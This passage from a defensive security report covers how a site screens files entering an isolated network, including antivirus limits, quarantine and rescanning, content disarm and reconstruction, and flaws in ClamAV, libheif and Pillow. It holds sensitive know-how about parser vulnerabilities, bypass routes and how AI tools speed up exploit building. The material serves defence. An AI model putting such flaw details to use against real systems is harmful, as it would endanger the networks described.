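Whichever rule applies, an engine that didn't examine the file should not count as a vote to admit it. VirusTotal's results include "timeout", "failure" and "type-unsupported" as well as "undetected", and software that only counts alarms treats all four as clean. This matters most for unusual formats such as Parquet, which many engines may not be able to read. However, rejecting every file with an incomplete scan blocks more files as engines are added. If each of twenty engines independently times out on one file in 1,000, about 2% of files will have at least one incomplete scan. The site may reasonably require, say, three completed scans by unrelated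 engines instead.

### Waiting for newer signatures

Holding files in quarantine and rescanning them before release gives vendors time to add signatures for new malware.

Haq and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much waiting improves detection. They followed 1,500 new samples on VirusTotal for 90 days. The average engine detected about 64% of them at the first scan and almost 69% after 30 days, then hardly improved. If a site imports 100,000 files a month and ten of them are new malware, one average engine would miss 3.6 of the ten when scanning on arrival and 3.1 when scanning 30 days later. Waiting would stop one more malicious file every two months but delay every file by a month. The gain was smaller with several engines, because another engine had often already detected the file.

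The study probably understates the value of a short wait. The first scan took place four to eleven days after people had submitted the samples, so the results miss any improvement in the first few days. A short wait also helps more at an offline kiosk, which starts with older signatures. With the weekly courier described earlier, a file that arrives on Wednesday is scanned with signatures that are five days old. Holding it until the next Monday allows a scan with signatures from two days after it arrived.

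Some malware stays hard to detect even after months. OPSWAT's *Quick Study of Anti-Malware Engine Detection Rates* followed one malicious file from November 2013. Four of 40 engines flagged it at first, and still only four did 150 days later. OPSWAT noted that in its other studies, detection usually rose eventually.

Waiting also does little against malware made for a single target, because vendors rarely write signatures for files they have never received. The site could upload a suspicious file to a public scanning service, but this might expose confidential material. OPSWAT, for example, may share files from its online service with engine vendors unless a commercial customer pays for private processing. Waiting could still help if the attacker has sent related versions to other victims, because a signature for the parts those versions share, like the one Hortea and colleagues found, could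 arrive in that time.

Keeping a file in quarantine for a few days can also help identify false alarms. Zhu and colleagues found that more than half of the verdict changes they recorded reversed the next day, so they recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days. A single alarm that disappears on the second day and does not return is more likely to have been a glitch.

A reasonable policy is to hold every non-urgent file until the kiosk has received signatures issued after the file arrived, and to hold programs for up to 30 days if the work allows it. For urgent files, the site can keep a copy outside the boundary, record its hash and keep rescanning the copy after releasing the original. If an engine flags the copy two weeks later, the malware may already have been running for that long, but staff can use the hash to find the file inside the network and check every machine that opened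 it.

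## Rebuilding documents and images

Antivirus engines can only stop attacks they recognise. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) avoids this limit by giving people inside the network only a rebuilt copy of each document or image.

### A PDF and a Word file, step by step

Suppose a supplier sends a 200-page pump manual as a PDF. A PDF consists of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts, pictures and blocks of text, and a table that gives each object's position in the file. One object, the catalogue, leads to all the pages and can also name an action for the PDF reader to carry out on opening. An attacker has tampered with this manual. It now has a script that runs on opening, a Windows program as an attachment, and a malformed picture that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader. The import path could rebuild the manual like this:

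1. Inside a sandbox, the rebuilder parses the file. It starts at the catalogue and follows the references from object to object, so it never reaches objects that the document doesn't use.
2. It keeps only the elements on its list of permitted content, which here are page sizes, characters and their positions, lines, and pictures. Scripts, opening actions and attachments are not on the list, so they stay behind.
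3. It validates what it kept. For example, each picture has to decode to exactly the number of pixels that it declares. The malformed picture fails, and the rebuilder either leaves a blank box in its place or refuses the whole manual, depending on the site's settings.
4. It writes a new PDF, generating all the objects and the table of positions itself.
5. It discards the original, or moves it to a quarantine outside the boundary if staff want to keep it as evidence. Only the new manual goes on to the next check.

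A modern Word file is a ZIP archive of pictures, embedded files and text. The text is stored as XML, a format that puts a label around each piece of content. Suppose the supplier also sends a maintenance schedule in Word, with a table of dates, a logo, an embedded spreadsheet, a macro that recalculates the dates, and a link to a template on an outside server, which could supply more macros. The rebuilder unpacks the archive within the usual limits and keeps the paragraphs, the table and their formatting. It sends the logo to an image rebuilder and the spreadsheet to a spreadsheet rebuilder, which go through the same steps. It then checks that the XML contains only permitted labels and writes a new archive without the link or the macro, so nobody has to decide whether the macro is malicious. The schedule looks the same, but its dates no longer update.

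### Choosing what to keep

Writing the list of permitted content takes detailed knowledge of the format. The NSA, the US signals intelligence and security agency, published at least 20 documents to help with this between 2010 and 2018, under the title *Inspection and Sanitization Guidance*. Most cover a single format, such as PDF, Rich Text Format (RTF), JPEG or PNG, and they are meant for developers of software that inspects and cleans files. According to the agency's abstracts, the guidance examines the elements of each format for the risks of data attack, data hiding and data disclosure. Attack is the main concern for an import path, though a place where data can hide can also hold part of an attack. According to the abstract for Office 2007 files, Word can store arbitrary data in a document, including video, sounds and hidden text.

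The PDF guidance does not discuss flaws in particular PDF readers, although the NSA used several readers in its analysis. This suits CDR, because a rule about an element, such as "drop all scripts", also covers undiscovered flaws. But the guidance documents are old. The PDF guidance dates from 2011, before a major revision of the format in 2017. A rebuilder that follows this guidance will drop any newer features, which may annoy users but is safe.

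In commercial products, the list appears as settings. Glasswall's *Content management*, a manual page from a British CDR maker, describes switches for forms, JavaScript, outside links, embedded files, metadata and PDF actions. OPSWAT's *Advanced configurations* describes options for Word macros: a site can remove them all, keep only those whose hashes it has approved, keep any with a valid digital signature, or do nothing, which lets every macro in. A signature shows who signed a macro but not that it is harmless, so an attacker with a stolen signing key could get a malicious one through. Approving individual hashes is safer, provided someone has reviewed each macro.

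### How much of the original to reuse

CDR products work in three quite different ways, and the name covers all of them.

Some tools edit the existing file, removing its active content and leaving the rest alone. GCSB calls this sanitisation in its New Zealand security manual and gives the example of deleting the JavaScript sections of a PDF, or renaming them so that the PDF reader no longer recognises them. Editing removes all scripts without judging whether they are malicious, so it stops new ones as well as old ones. Users lose little besides macros and other interactive features. But the software has to find every script, and PDF allows several spellings of the same name. For example, "/J#61vaScript" means the same as "/JavaScript", because "#61" is a code for the letter "a". Software that searches only for the ordinary spelling would miss it. Editing also leaves malformed pictures and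 fonts untouched, so it offers little protection against parser flaws.

Other products extract the content and build a new file, as with the pump manual. This also removes malformed structure, unused objects and any appended second file. The protection doesn't depend on knowing the attack, because the rebuilder generates the new structure itself. Users lose every feature that the rebuilder doesn't support. The cleaning procedure in NSA's *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008), written for people who publish PDFs, similarly loses forms, layers, 3D models and media.

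The most drastic design converts each page to pixels and builds a new document from them. Only the page's appearance survives, so scripts, fonts and malformed images are lost.

| Design | Attacks it stops | What can still get through | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the existing file | Scripts, macros and launch commands that the software finds | Disguised scripts; exploits in pictures, fonts or file structure | Macros and interactive features |
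| Build a new file from extracted content | Active content, malformed structure, hidden objects and appended files | Exploits in complex parts that the rebuilder copies whole, such as fonts | Signatures and all unsupported features |
| Flatten pages to pixels | Nearly everything that acts on the program opening the file | False or misleading content | Editing, formulas, links and exact text |

GCSB considers conversion to another format safer than sanitisation, and says agencies should sanitise only where conversion isn't appropriate. Its examples include converting a Word document to a PDF, a presentation to a series of JPEGs, and a PDF to plain text. These conversions are not equally safe, because plain text is about as simple as a format can be, while the computer inside the network needs a full PDF reader to open a PDF.

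### Dangerzone

Dangerzone is a free program that flattens documents for people, such as journalists, who have to open files from strangers. Micah Lee created it, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation now maintains it. *Dangerzone containers that contain containers that contain attackers* (2025), a FOSDEM conference talk, explains that the main application never opens the suspicious document. It starts a sandbox and passes the document in. Software in the sandbox converts the document to a PDF if necessary, draws each page, and sends back the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The application then turns the pixels into a new PDF.

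The sandbox returns raw pixels instead of a new PDF because the developers assume that the document may have taken over the sandbox. A hijacked sandbox could return a malicious PDF, but it can do very little with raw pixels. At 150 dots per inch, an A4 page is 1,240 by 1,754 pixels, or 6,524,880 bytes at three bytes per pixel. A program that receives the page needs only the two dimensions and that many bytes, and it can reject anything longer or shorter.

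Since version 0.7.0, Dangerzone's sandbox has also used gVisor, a layer that handles a program's requests to the operating system so that few of them reach the real kernel. An attacker who takes over the document software now has to break out of gVisor as well. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) describes the change.

In an older description of Dangerzone, a second sandbox turns the pixels back into a PDF. In a later description, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone*, this step happens outside any sandbox. That seems reasonable for raw pixels, which are simple to read, but a little less safe for text recognition, a complicated process that also runs on the attacker's pixels. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) says that on a Mac only the stages up to the page images run in the sandbox, and text recognition comes later.

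Text recognition makes the new PDF searchable but introduces errors. If it reads 99.9% of characters correctly and a page has 2,000 characters, the searchable text of the 200-page pump manual will contain about 400 errors. The page images still show the right characters, so someone reading the manual won't notice, but someone who copies a pressure setting out of it might get the wrong number. Flattening also uses a lot of space and computing power. The manual's pixels take up 1.3 GB before compression, and the application takes up 2.2 GB, according to The Eclectic Light Company.

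A hijacked sandbox can also produce a false page, for example one that gives a pressure limit of 16 bar instead of 6. This adds little risk if the sandbox processes only one document, because an attacker who controls the file could have put the false number in it directly. The risk is much greater if the sandbox processes many documents, because a malicious file could alter the legitimate ones that come after it. Using a fresh sandbox for every document prevents this.

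### The makers' case against detection

Companies that sell CDR argue that it is better than looking for attacks. Everfox, which makes equipment for connecting secure networks, says that a program that inspects incoming PDFs may leave some data unchecked, and that a malicious file can attack the program itself. Everfox's product instead extracts information that describes the PDF, immediately discards the original, and builds a new PDF from the description. The company says this removes "even zero-day attacks". Deep Secure's *Government Safely Uploading Data* (2020), a case study of a portal where citizens submit documents, goes further and calls the rebuilt files "risk-free".

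The argument about zero-days is mostly right, because the age of a flaw makes no difference as long as the rebuilder drops or regenerates the part of the file that triggers it. A rebuilder that drops scripts and re-encodes images would probably have disarmed the PDFs whose hidden attack code nearly all the scanners missed in the 2019 test.

However, a hostile file can attack CDR software just as it can attack a scanner. A rebuilder also has to parse the file, often in more depth than a scanner does, and its parser can have flaws too. Everfox in effect accepts this, because it offers customers who need more security an arrangement that extracts the content on one machine and builds the new file on another. An attacker who takes over the extracting machine can then send only descriptions to the building machine.

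CDR changes every file in a delivery, whereas a scanner that wrongly flags one harmless file in 10,000 inconveniences only a few people. CDR also gives no verdict on the files it rebuilds, so a site can receive a clean manual and never learn that someone tried to attack it through a supplier. A site should therefore still scan the originals, log what the rebuilder removed, and keep suspicious originals outside the isolated network.

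### Converting on one side and verifying on the other

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a design for importing data that still works if an attacker takes over the converter. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises this "pattern for safely importing data" as three measures. The site converts complex files into a simple format that software can verify, checks the syntax and meaning of the result, and prevents active code such as macros from running on the destination system.

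In the maintenance schedule example, a converter outside the boundary turns the Word file into a plain list of records, such as "heading", "paragraph" and "table row", each containing only characters. The list crosses a one-way link to a verifier, which first checks the syntax, for instance that every record has a permitted type and matches its declared length. It then checks the meaning, for instance that every row has as many cells as the table has columns and that the dates are real. If the list passes, a program inside the network uses it to write a new Word file.

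The site can assume that a hostile document will eventually take over the converter, because the converter has to parse Word files. The attacker could then send anything across the link, but the verifier would accept only records in the simple format. Reading that format takes little code, so reviewers can examine all of the code. An ordinary rebuilder produces another Word file or PDF, which is almost as hard to verify as the original.

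Some makers put the verifier in hardware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes software that transforms the data and a chip that verifies it. The chip is a field-programmable gate array, whose circuits an engineer configures for a particular task. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes an appliance with a server on each network and hardware that lets imports flow only one way. The appliance also has a protocol break, which ends the network connection on one side and starts a new one on the other, so that an attacker can't exploit the details of the connection.

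Glasswall gives XML as one possible choice for the simple format, but GCSB notes that XML files can have other files encoded inside them. If a converter encoded the whole Word file as text in a single XML field, the verifier would accept it as valid XML, and the macro would cross the boundary intact. The verifier's rules therefore have to forbid fields that can hold arbitrary data.

On 29 May 2026 the NCSC published *Cross domain approach and architecture*, for organisations that face attackers able to build or obtain zero-days and combine several attacks. It focuses on understanding the whole flow of data, rather than placing one appliance between two networks, and describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency is deprecating its original import pattern and will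 replace it over time. A site designing a new import path should start from the 2026 guidance, but the case for verifying a simple format at the boundary is as strong as before.

In the United States, the NSA's "Raise the Bar" specification instead requires complex documents to be filtered several times before they move between networks, according to Federal Times' *How agencies can bolster cyber infiltration, 'exfiltration' defenses*. A file that takes over the first filter can then attack the second only through whatever output the first can send. Repeated filtering works best with filters from different makers, because two products that rely on the same PDF library could both be compromised through the same flaw, much as two antivirus products with the same engine miss the same malware.

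### Harmful content that looks normal

Even a rebuilder that works perfectly can copy something harmful because it is on the list of permitted content.

Most PDFs include their own fonts, because without them a page may show the wrong symbols. But a font is a complicated file that needs its own parser. In 2011 the spying malware Duqu arrived in a Word document with an embedded font that exploited a then-unknown flaw in Windows. A rebuilder that copied that font into a new document would have copied the exploit too. It could avoid this by using the site's own fonts, but line breaks would shift and a few symbols would be missing. It could also reconstruct the font from the outlines of its characters, which takes much more work.

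GCSB suggests converting spreadsheets to comma-separated values (CSV), a plain-text table format that cannot contain macros. However, most spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with "=" as a formula, so harmless text in the original can become a formula when someone opens the CSV file. The converter has to refuse such cells or mark them as text.

Images can also carry an attack in their pixels. An image rebuilder that converts PNG files to uncompressed BMP could expose a hidden program, as the macro in the Lazarus attack did. Keeping the output in PNG leaves the hidden bytes compressed. Resizing the image slightly or saving it as a JPEG usually scrambles them.

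Content that works by persuading a person also survives every reconstruction design. For example, a QR code can still be scanned after the document is flattened into an image.

### What rebuilding destroys

A digital signature covers the exact bytes of a file, so it doesn't match a rebuilt copy. GCSB says a filter should check any signature before letting the content through, and drop or quarantine files that fail. The import path can check the signature before rebuilding, record who signed the original, and add the site's own signature to the copy. The new signature proves only that the copy came from the import path. If a contract may end up in court, the site needs to keep the original outside the isolated network.

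CDR can't help with source code or executable programs, because removing the active content would leave nothing.

A rebuilder could copy the numbers from a safetensors file of model weights into a new file, but this adds almost no protection after full validation, which already ensures that the file contains nothing except correctly sized arrays. The new file may also no longer match the hash that the supplier published. Changing the numbers, as image rebuilders do when they save a JPEG again, would change how the model behaves.

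Removing a photo's metadata deletes the date and location, and it can leave the photo sideways if the camera recorded the orientation there. A digital map may also store its coordinates in metadata, and without them it is only a picture of the terrain. A site that imports maps could copy the coordinates into a separate text file after checking that each is a valid number.

### Archives

An archive has to go through CDR one file at a time, and GCSB says that agencies should block whatever they can't inspect.

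Suppose an archive has 30 PDFs, eight photos, a signed program and a password-protected spreadsheet. The rebuilder can produce new copies of the PDFs and photos. The program has to take the separate route for software, and the spreadsheet can't be rebuilt unless the supplier sends the password. The site could hold all 40 files until it has dealt with the program and the spreadsheet, or it could deliver the other 38 with a list of what is missing. Partial delivery is usually more practical, but it must include the list, because otherwise someone may assume that the supplier never sent the spreadsheet.

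Office documents raise the same issue because they can contain other files, which can contain further files. OPSWAT's product rebuilds embedded files to a depth the site chooses. The site can also set it to remove any chart that is nested too deeply or that it fails to rebuild, which applies the fail-closed rule to part of a document. Receiving a report with a missing chart is better than receiving an unchecked chart, as long as the page shows where the missing chart was.

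### Evidence from two research tools

*Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) presents DeepCDR, a rebuilder for RTF, an older word-processing format that attackers commonly exploit. According to the study, DeepCDR is the first CDR system with published measurements of validation, prevention rate and the effect on a document's appearance. On a well-known dataset, it disarmed the malicious components and the rebuilt files remained usable. These results are encouraging, but the developers were testing their own tool, and only on RTF. They also stress that formats differ so much that each needs separate handling, so good results on RTF are weak evidence about PDFs.

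The other tool is ImSan, the image rebuilder that disarmed all 392 polyglots in the test by Koch and colleagues. It loads an image into Pillow, a Python image library, and writes the picture to a new file without any metadata. This drops anything stored before or after the picture or in its comment fields. The team drew the test files at random from their collection of image polyglots and examined the rebuilt versions by hand, so the result did not depend on their own detector.

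With no failures in 392 files, the true failure rate for similar files is probably below 0.8%. That estimate doesn't cover images that hide data in their pixels or attack Pillow. The test polyglots were harmless combinations of ordinary files, and none was built to take over the rebuilder. Koch and colleagues advise running ImSan in an isolated environment in case a file does take it over, and they note two flaws reported in Pillow in 2022. Applying the allowlist first also helps, because ImSan supports 21 image formats and a site may need only PNG and JPEG.

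The same study allows a rare direct comparison between rebuilding and detection. Before building ImSan, the team wrote YARA rules to find extra content in images, and these caught only 82.08% of the polyglots. The rules needed a pattern for each kind of hidden file, and scripts often have no fixed pattern. ImSan avoided this problem because it didn't have to identify the hidden file.

Neither study tested a commercial product. Koch and colleagues left that to future work, along with non-image polyglots and ways of bypassing CDR. The RTF study found that the literature emphasises CDR's importance but lacks detailed discussion of its effectiveness and drawbacks. Apart from a product test by SE Labs, buyers have little evidence beyond the makers' claims of how often a rebuilt PDF is safe or how often it loses a table.

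## When the checking software is attacked

Scanners and rebuilders have to read hostile files, so parser flaws can affect them as well as the programs inside the network. An attacker who takes over a scanner can make it approve malware. An attacker who takes over a rebuilder can put malware into the files it produces or change a figure in someone's document.

### Why checkers are easy to reach

People inside an isolated network may need only five or six file formats. An antivirus engine reads far more, because malware can arrive in any of them. Between July and November 2026, ClamAV fixed flaws in its code for PDFs, emails, Windows help files, installers, disk images, Mac programs and five types of archive, among others. An attacker can target the engine's weakest parser, even if nobody at the site has ever used the format it reads. The attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into opening the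 file, because the scanner opens whatever it receives.

Much of this code is written in C or C++, where a program can read or write outside the memory it has reserved unless the programmer adds a check. A memory-safe language such as Rust adds those checks automatically and stops the program when one fails.

Some flaws in this code only crash the program or keep it busy, which delays deliveries but lets nothing in if the import path fails closed. A flaw that lets the program read outside its reserved memory can leak data, such as part of the previous file. If the program can be made to write there, a skilled attacker can sometimes use the flaw to run code. Modern operating systems make this difficult, so nobody can be sure a particular flaw allows it until someone has done it.

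### ClamAV's record

ClamAV is a useful example because it is open source and the project publishes descriptions of the flaws it fixes. Commercial engines may have just as many flaws, but outsiders can't read their code.

In June 2025, ClamAV (2025) fixed CVE-2025-20260, a flaw in its PDF parser that could overwrite memory. A crafted PDF could trigger it only if the site had raised the maximum file size to at least 1,024 MB and the maximum data per scan to at least 1,025 MB. The defaults are far lower, so most users were safe. But a site that had raised both limits to scan training shards of more than 1 GB would have been vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2025-20260* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-20260*, the likely result was a crash, and code execution was possible but "unproven".

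The table below counts each flaw once, under the most serious effect that ClamAV describes.

| Release | Flaws with a CVE number | Could overwrite memory | Could crash or misread memory | Could stall a scan or exceed limits | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 (June 2025) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The PDF flaw needed limits of at least 1,024 MB per file and 1,025 MB per scan |
| 1.5.3 (July 2026) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | One flaw that could overwrite memory dates back to 2004 |
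| 1.5.4 (August 2026) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | The remaining flaw could write files outside the temporary folder |
| 1.5.5 (November 2026) | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | One flaw was in the way Rust code passed text to C code |

The three releases in 2026 fixed 25 flaws, ten of which could overwrite memory. ClamAV's notes don't report that anyone ran code through any of the 25. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans ClamAV* (2026) lists denial of service, leaked data and bypassed security policy as risks of the November flaws, but not code execution. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer can fix a memory error without spending weeks finding out whether it is exploitable, while an attacker may be willing to spend that time.

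Applying the file-type allowlist before the scan would have blocked most of the ten. Four were in code that unpacks compressed Windows programs. Another four involved 7z archives, ZIP archives, Windows help files and disk partition tables. A training cluster could refuse all of these except ZIP archives, which its own unpacker would open before ClamAV received the contents.

The other two are harder to avoid. One was in the email-handling code and needed certain phishing signatures. An email is plain text, so an allowlist that admits any valid text would let it through. The other was in the code that writes log messages, which can include text from many kinds of file.

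ClamAV also contains copies of other projects' code, which can miss fixes for years. The June 2025 release corrected a memory error in its copy of a decompression library. The library's developers had fixed the error in version 18.03, released in 2018.

### HEIF Heist

A single flawed library can expose many products to attack. *HEIF Heist*, published in 2026 by the security research company Hacktron, describes attacks on a range of online services through libheif and a related library. Libheif decodes AVIF and HEIF images, including the HEIC photos that iPhones take. Developers often include it without knowing, because it comes inside larger image tools such as ImageMagick.

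The best-documented attack took place on 25 July 2026. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how they got from an image upload on OpenAI's public forum to several employees' ChatGPT accounts, using a weakness in the company's login system. One employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave them access to internal code. To prove this without reading anything confidential, they used the account to submit a proposed change. Blanco (2026) reports in *Falla libheif OpenAI* that OpenAI fixed the problem in about 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

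The forum ran on Discourse, software that normally checks images with a small library. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, explains that this library could not read HEIC files, so Discourse passed them to ImageMagick, which called libheif. An import path that fails closed would have refused an image its checker couldn't read, rather than passing it to a much more complex program.

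The libheif project had 67 days earlier published a fix for the flaw Cornelißen identifies, CVE-2026-32882. But Discourse's software image was based on the Debian operating system, which still supplied older versions of libheif.

Hacktron's list of affected services is long, and the public evidence for each one varies.

| Service | What Hacktron says was possible | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
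| OpenAI | Copying private code | A dated account with the number of the proposed change |
| Next.js, a web framework | Running code without logging in | A critical fix from Next.js that matches the description |
| Discourse | Running code as a logged-in user | A Discourse security advisory |
| GitHub Enterprise | Running code as a logged-in user | GitHub's release notes and a CVE number |
| Slack | Running code and leaking files | A short video |
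| Meta | Running code through an image upload | An advisory from libheif, not from Meta |

The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) confirms that the Next.js flaw affected sites that had turned on AVIF optimisation. The claims about Slack and Meta may well be true, but Hacktron is their main source. Laurente-Ticong's *WordPress HEIC Attack Can Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers also ran code on WordPress servers through HEIC uploads.

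The libheif advisory describes the flaw as much milder than Hacktron does. The advisory text in Intruder's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) mentions only a read outside reserved memory, which could crash the program or leak data. A read cannot run code by itself. Hacktron calls its flaw a heap overflow, which normally means a write, so either the advisory understated the problem or the attack used another flaw as well. The same libheif release also fixed a flaw that could overwrite memory, described in Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026). The decoder reserved memory according to the image's declared dimensions and then copied in all the data the file supplied, the same mistake as in the 100-by-100-pixel example at the start.

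Both libheif flaws scored 7.1 for severity, below the 9.8 given to the ClamAV flaw that nobody has shown can be used to run code. A site that uses these scores to decide which patches to delay could easily delay the wrong one.

Hacktron says its researchers had to identify the version of libheif on each server and tailor the images to it, and some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. But it also says that an AI agent using a model like GPT-5.6 Sol shortened the process, from first probe to running code, to roughly one to three days.

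An attacker can't probe an offline kiosk this way, but a large image dataset could carry thousands of attempts in one delivery. Suppose each crafted image has a one-in-2,000 chance of taking over the converter and otherwise crashes it. If the converter restarts after every crash, the chance that at least one of 5,000 images succeeds is about 92%. If the import path stops the whole batch after three crashes, the chance falls to about 0.15%. Ordinary damaged images should produce an error message rather than a crash, so this rule shouldn't stop many harmless deliveries.

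Spyware makers were exploiting image parsers long before HEIF Heist. Hacktron cites FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 exploit that put Pegasus spyware on iPhones without their owners tapping anything, and a 2023 flaw in libwebp, an image library that web browsers also used.

### Flaws in writing the new file

A rebuilder also has to write a new file, and that step can have flaws. Pillow, the Python library that the image rebuilder ImSan uses, had several such flaws.

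Pillow 13.0.0, released on 16 October 2026, was a large security update. TrustList's *Pillow 13.0.0 closes 39 more flaws, two of them rated critical* lists 39 advisories, plus one for a bundled library. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026), nobody is known to have used any of the flaws in an attack. The table covers the flaws that matter most to a rebuilder.

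| What triggers the flaw | Published effect | How a rebuilder can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a crafted FlashPix image, if an optional package is present | Code execution demonstrated | Accept only PNG and JPEG, and leave the package out |
| Opening an EPS image with a crafted file name | Can run commands through another program, Ghostscript | Replace file names with numbers |
| Making a thumbnail of a crafted lossless JPEG | Crash | Install the update |
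| Saving a compressed TIFF to memory | Crash; code execution only with a second flaw | Save to disk or in another format |
| Saving a crafted TIFF again | Crash, or leaked memory | Save in another format |

The FlashPix flaw is the most serious for a server that opens any image, because Pillow recognises a file's format by its contents, even if the file is named "photo.jpg". A program can limit the formats Pillow accepts, and a rebuilder that excludes FlashPix never runs the FlashPix code.

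The flaw in saving compressed TIFFs had been in Pillow since 2013. A rebuilder could open a malicious TIFF safely and then be attacked while saving the rebuilt copy. vuln.today's *Python Pillow* adds that the attacker needs to control data that Pillow copies into the new file, such as certain TIFF fields or the image's colour profile. ImSan drops metadata, so this flaw probably didn't affect it, but a rebuilder that keeps colour profiles to make photos look right might have been vulnerable.

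Pillow has had other flaws of this kind. Pillow's *11.3.0 (2025-07-01)* (2025) reported an overflow when saving compressed DDS images. Debian's *CVE-2026-59198* describes a later flaw that could copy bytes from the program's memory into a saved TGA image. If one process rebuilds files for several projects, a leak like this could put part of one project's confidential document into another project's picture. Using a new process for each file prevents this.

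Everfox offers to split the work between two machines, where the first takes the original file apart and the second builds a new one from a description of its contents. This helps because building a PDF is much simpler than taking one apart. But if the description includes a colour profile copied from the original, the second machine has to handle data the attacker wrote.

### AI bug-finding and slow patching

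AI is now finding old flaws that people had missed. ClamAV credits seven of its 25 flaws from 2026 at least partly to an AI company, an AI laboratory or an automated bug-finding tool. The security firm Trail of Bits, working with Anthropic, found all three of the July flaws that could overwrite memory, which had been in ClamAV since 2004, 2007 and 2009. Anthropic also used Claude to find the flaw in Pillow's JPEG thumbnails, and a security firm confirmed it by hand.

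Each of these fixes removes a flaw that an attacker could have used unnoticed. Attackers are probably finding some of the same flaws. Separate researchers independently reported three of ClamAV's 25 flaws, and there is no reason to think that only people who report flaws find them.

The flaws don't seem to be running out. ClamAV fixed more in November than in July, though this may only mean that more people were looking. Developers also keep adding new flaws. Two of the ZIP flaws that ClamAV fixed in August existed only in version 1.5.0 and later, and Pillow's DDS flaw came with a new feature in version 11.2.0.

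AI helps attackers mainly after a fix comes out, because they can use the fix to find the flaw. Building a working attack used to take so long that a site could often safely wait a few weeks before updating. Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5 built the exploit for OpenAI's forum in hours rather than days.

A site that updates its kiosk's engines at the start of each quarter would have installed ClamAV's August fixes on 1 October, 55 days after their release. If an attacker needed three days to build an exploit, the kiosk would have been exposed for 52 of those days, compared with at most four at a site that updated within a week. For now, AI bug-finding therefore helps sites that patch within days and makes things worse for those that patch every few months.

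Staff can patch even an offline kiosk quickly, because it stands outside the isolated network and updating it doesn't disturb any machine inside. The courier who brings new signatures every Monday could bring engine updates too. Staff can test each update on a spare kiosk with harmless and known malicious files before installing it on the others. If a fix isn't ready or fails the test, they can turn off the affected parser and refuse that format until they have a working fix.

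Owners should also ask the vendor which third-party libraries the product contains. Otherwise, a kiosk owner may read about a flaw in libheif without realising that the kiosk uses it.

### Containing a compromised checker

Patches can't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A site should therefore assume that some file will eventually take over a scanner or converter, and arrange the machines so that this achieves little:

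1. Apply the file-type allowlist before any complex program opens the file, and turn off parsers for all other formats.
2. Give each engine its own sandbox and a read-only copy of the file.
3. Cut the sandbox off from the network. Let it return only a short answer in a fixed form, such as "nothing found", "flagged" or "failed".
4. Run the engine under an account with few rights, no passwords or signing keys, and one temporary folder.
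5. Enforce limits on time, memory and disk space from outside the sandbox. Treat a crash as a failed check, and stop the batch after a few crashes.
6. Run each batch on a disposable virtual machine, and delete the machine afterwards.
7. Convert accepted files into a simple format in a separate sandbox, and send the result to a small verifier on another machine.
8. Pass on only what the verifier accepts.

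The sandbox has to be separate from the program it contains. A rebuilder that uses Ghostscript to flatten PDFs, for example, needs a second barrier around Ghostscript. Ghostscript, which converts PDFs and other documents into images, restricts what a document can make it do, but *Ghostscript sandbox escape reaches apps via file uploads* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that let crafted files escape those restrictions and run commands. Ghostscript's developers had fixed another serious flaw in September, which could let a PDF with a crafted JPEG 2000 image overwrite memory and perhaps run code (Security NEXT, *PDF処理ソフト「Ghostscript」の深刻な脆弱性*, 2026).

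PandoraBox runs each detection tool in its own sandbox. Ordinary sandboxes on one computer share a kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker out of all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it takes longer to start and uses more memory.

Some engines detect less malware without a network connection, as AV-Comparatives' offline scores show. A site that wants the extra detection can let one engine contact its vendor's servers from a separate machine. An attacker who takes over that engine could send out the files it scans, so confidential deliveries should skip it.

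Batch size is a compromise between safety and speed. A fresh virtual machine for every file is safest, but if each one takes two seconds to start, a million files would need about 23 days of start-up time. With 1,000 files per batch, start-up takes about 33 minutes in total, and a successful attack can reach at most 999 other files. If the verifier later rejects anything from a batch, the site should discard all of that batch's output and reprocess the files in smaller groups.

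#### Memory-safe parsers

Writing parsers in a memory-safe language removes the most dangerous kind of flaw, memory corruption. ClamAV's parser for ALZ archives, for example, is written in Rust. Malformed archives could make it abort the scan or skip some limits, but the ClamAV project reports no way for them to overwrite memory.

Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in logic, such as an endless loop or a limit that the programmer forgot to check. It also can't protect the C code it works with. In the logging flaw from November, ClamAV's Rust code passed text from a file to a C function that treated the text as formatting instructions, and this could corrupt memory. A product that is only partly written in Rust therefore still needs a sandbox.

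A small verifier like the one in the NCSC's import pattern is a much more realistic place to start than rewriting a whole antivirus engine, which would take years and is beyond most sites. For images, the verifier could receive raw pixels, as Dangerzone's main application does, and write a PNG using nothing else from the original. One person could review all the code for receiving and checking the pixels in an afternoon, though the verifier would still accept a wrong picture from a hijacked converter.

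### Whether to add another engine

Each extra antivirus engine may catch malware that the others miss, but it also adds parsers for an attacker to exploit. When all the engines run on the same machine with high privileges, a vulnerability in one can be enough for an attacker to take over the kiosk.

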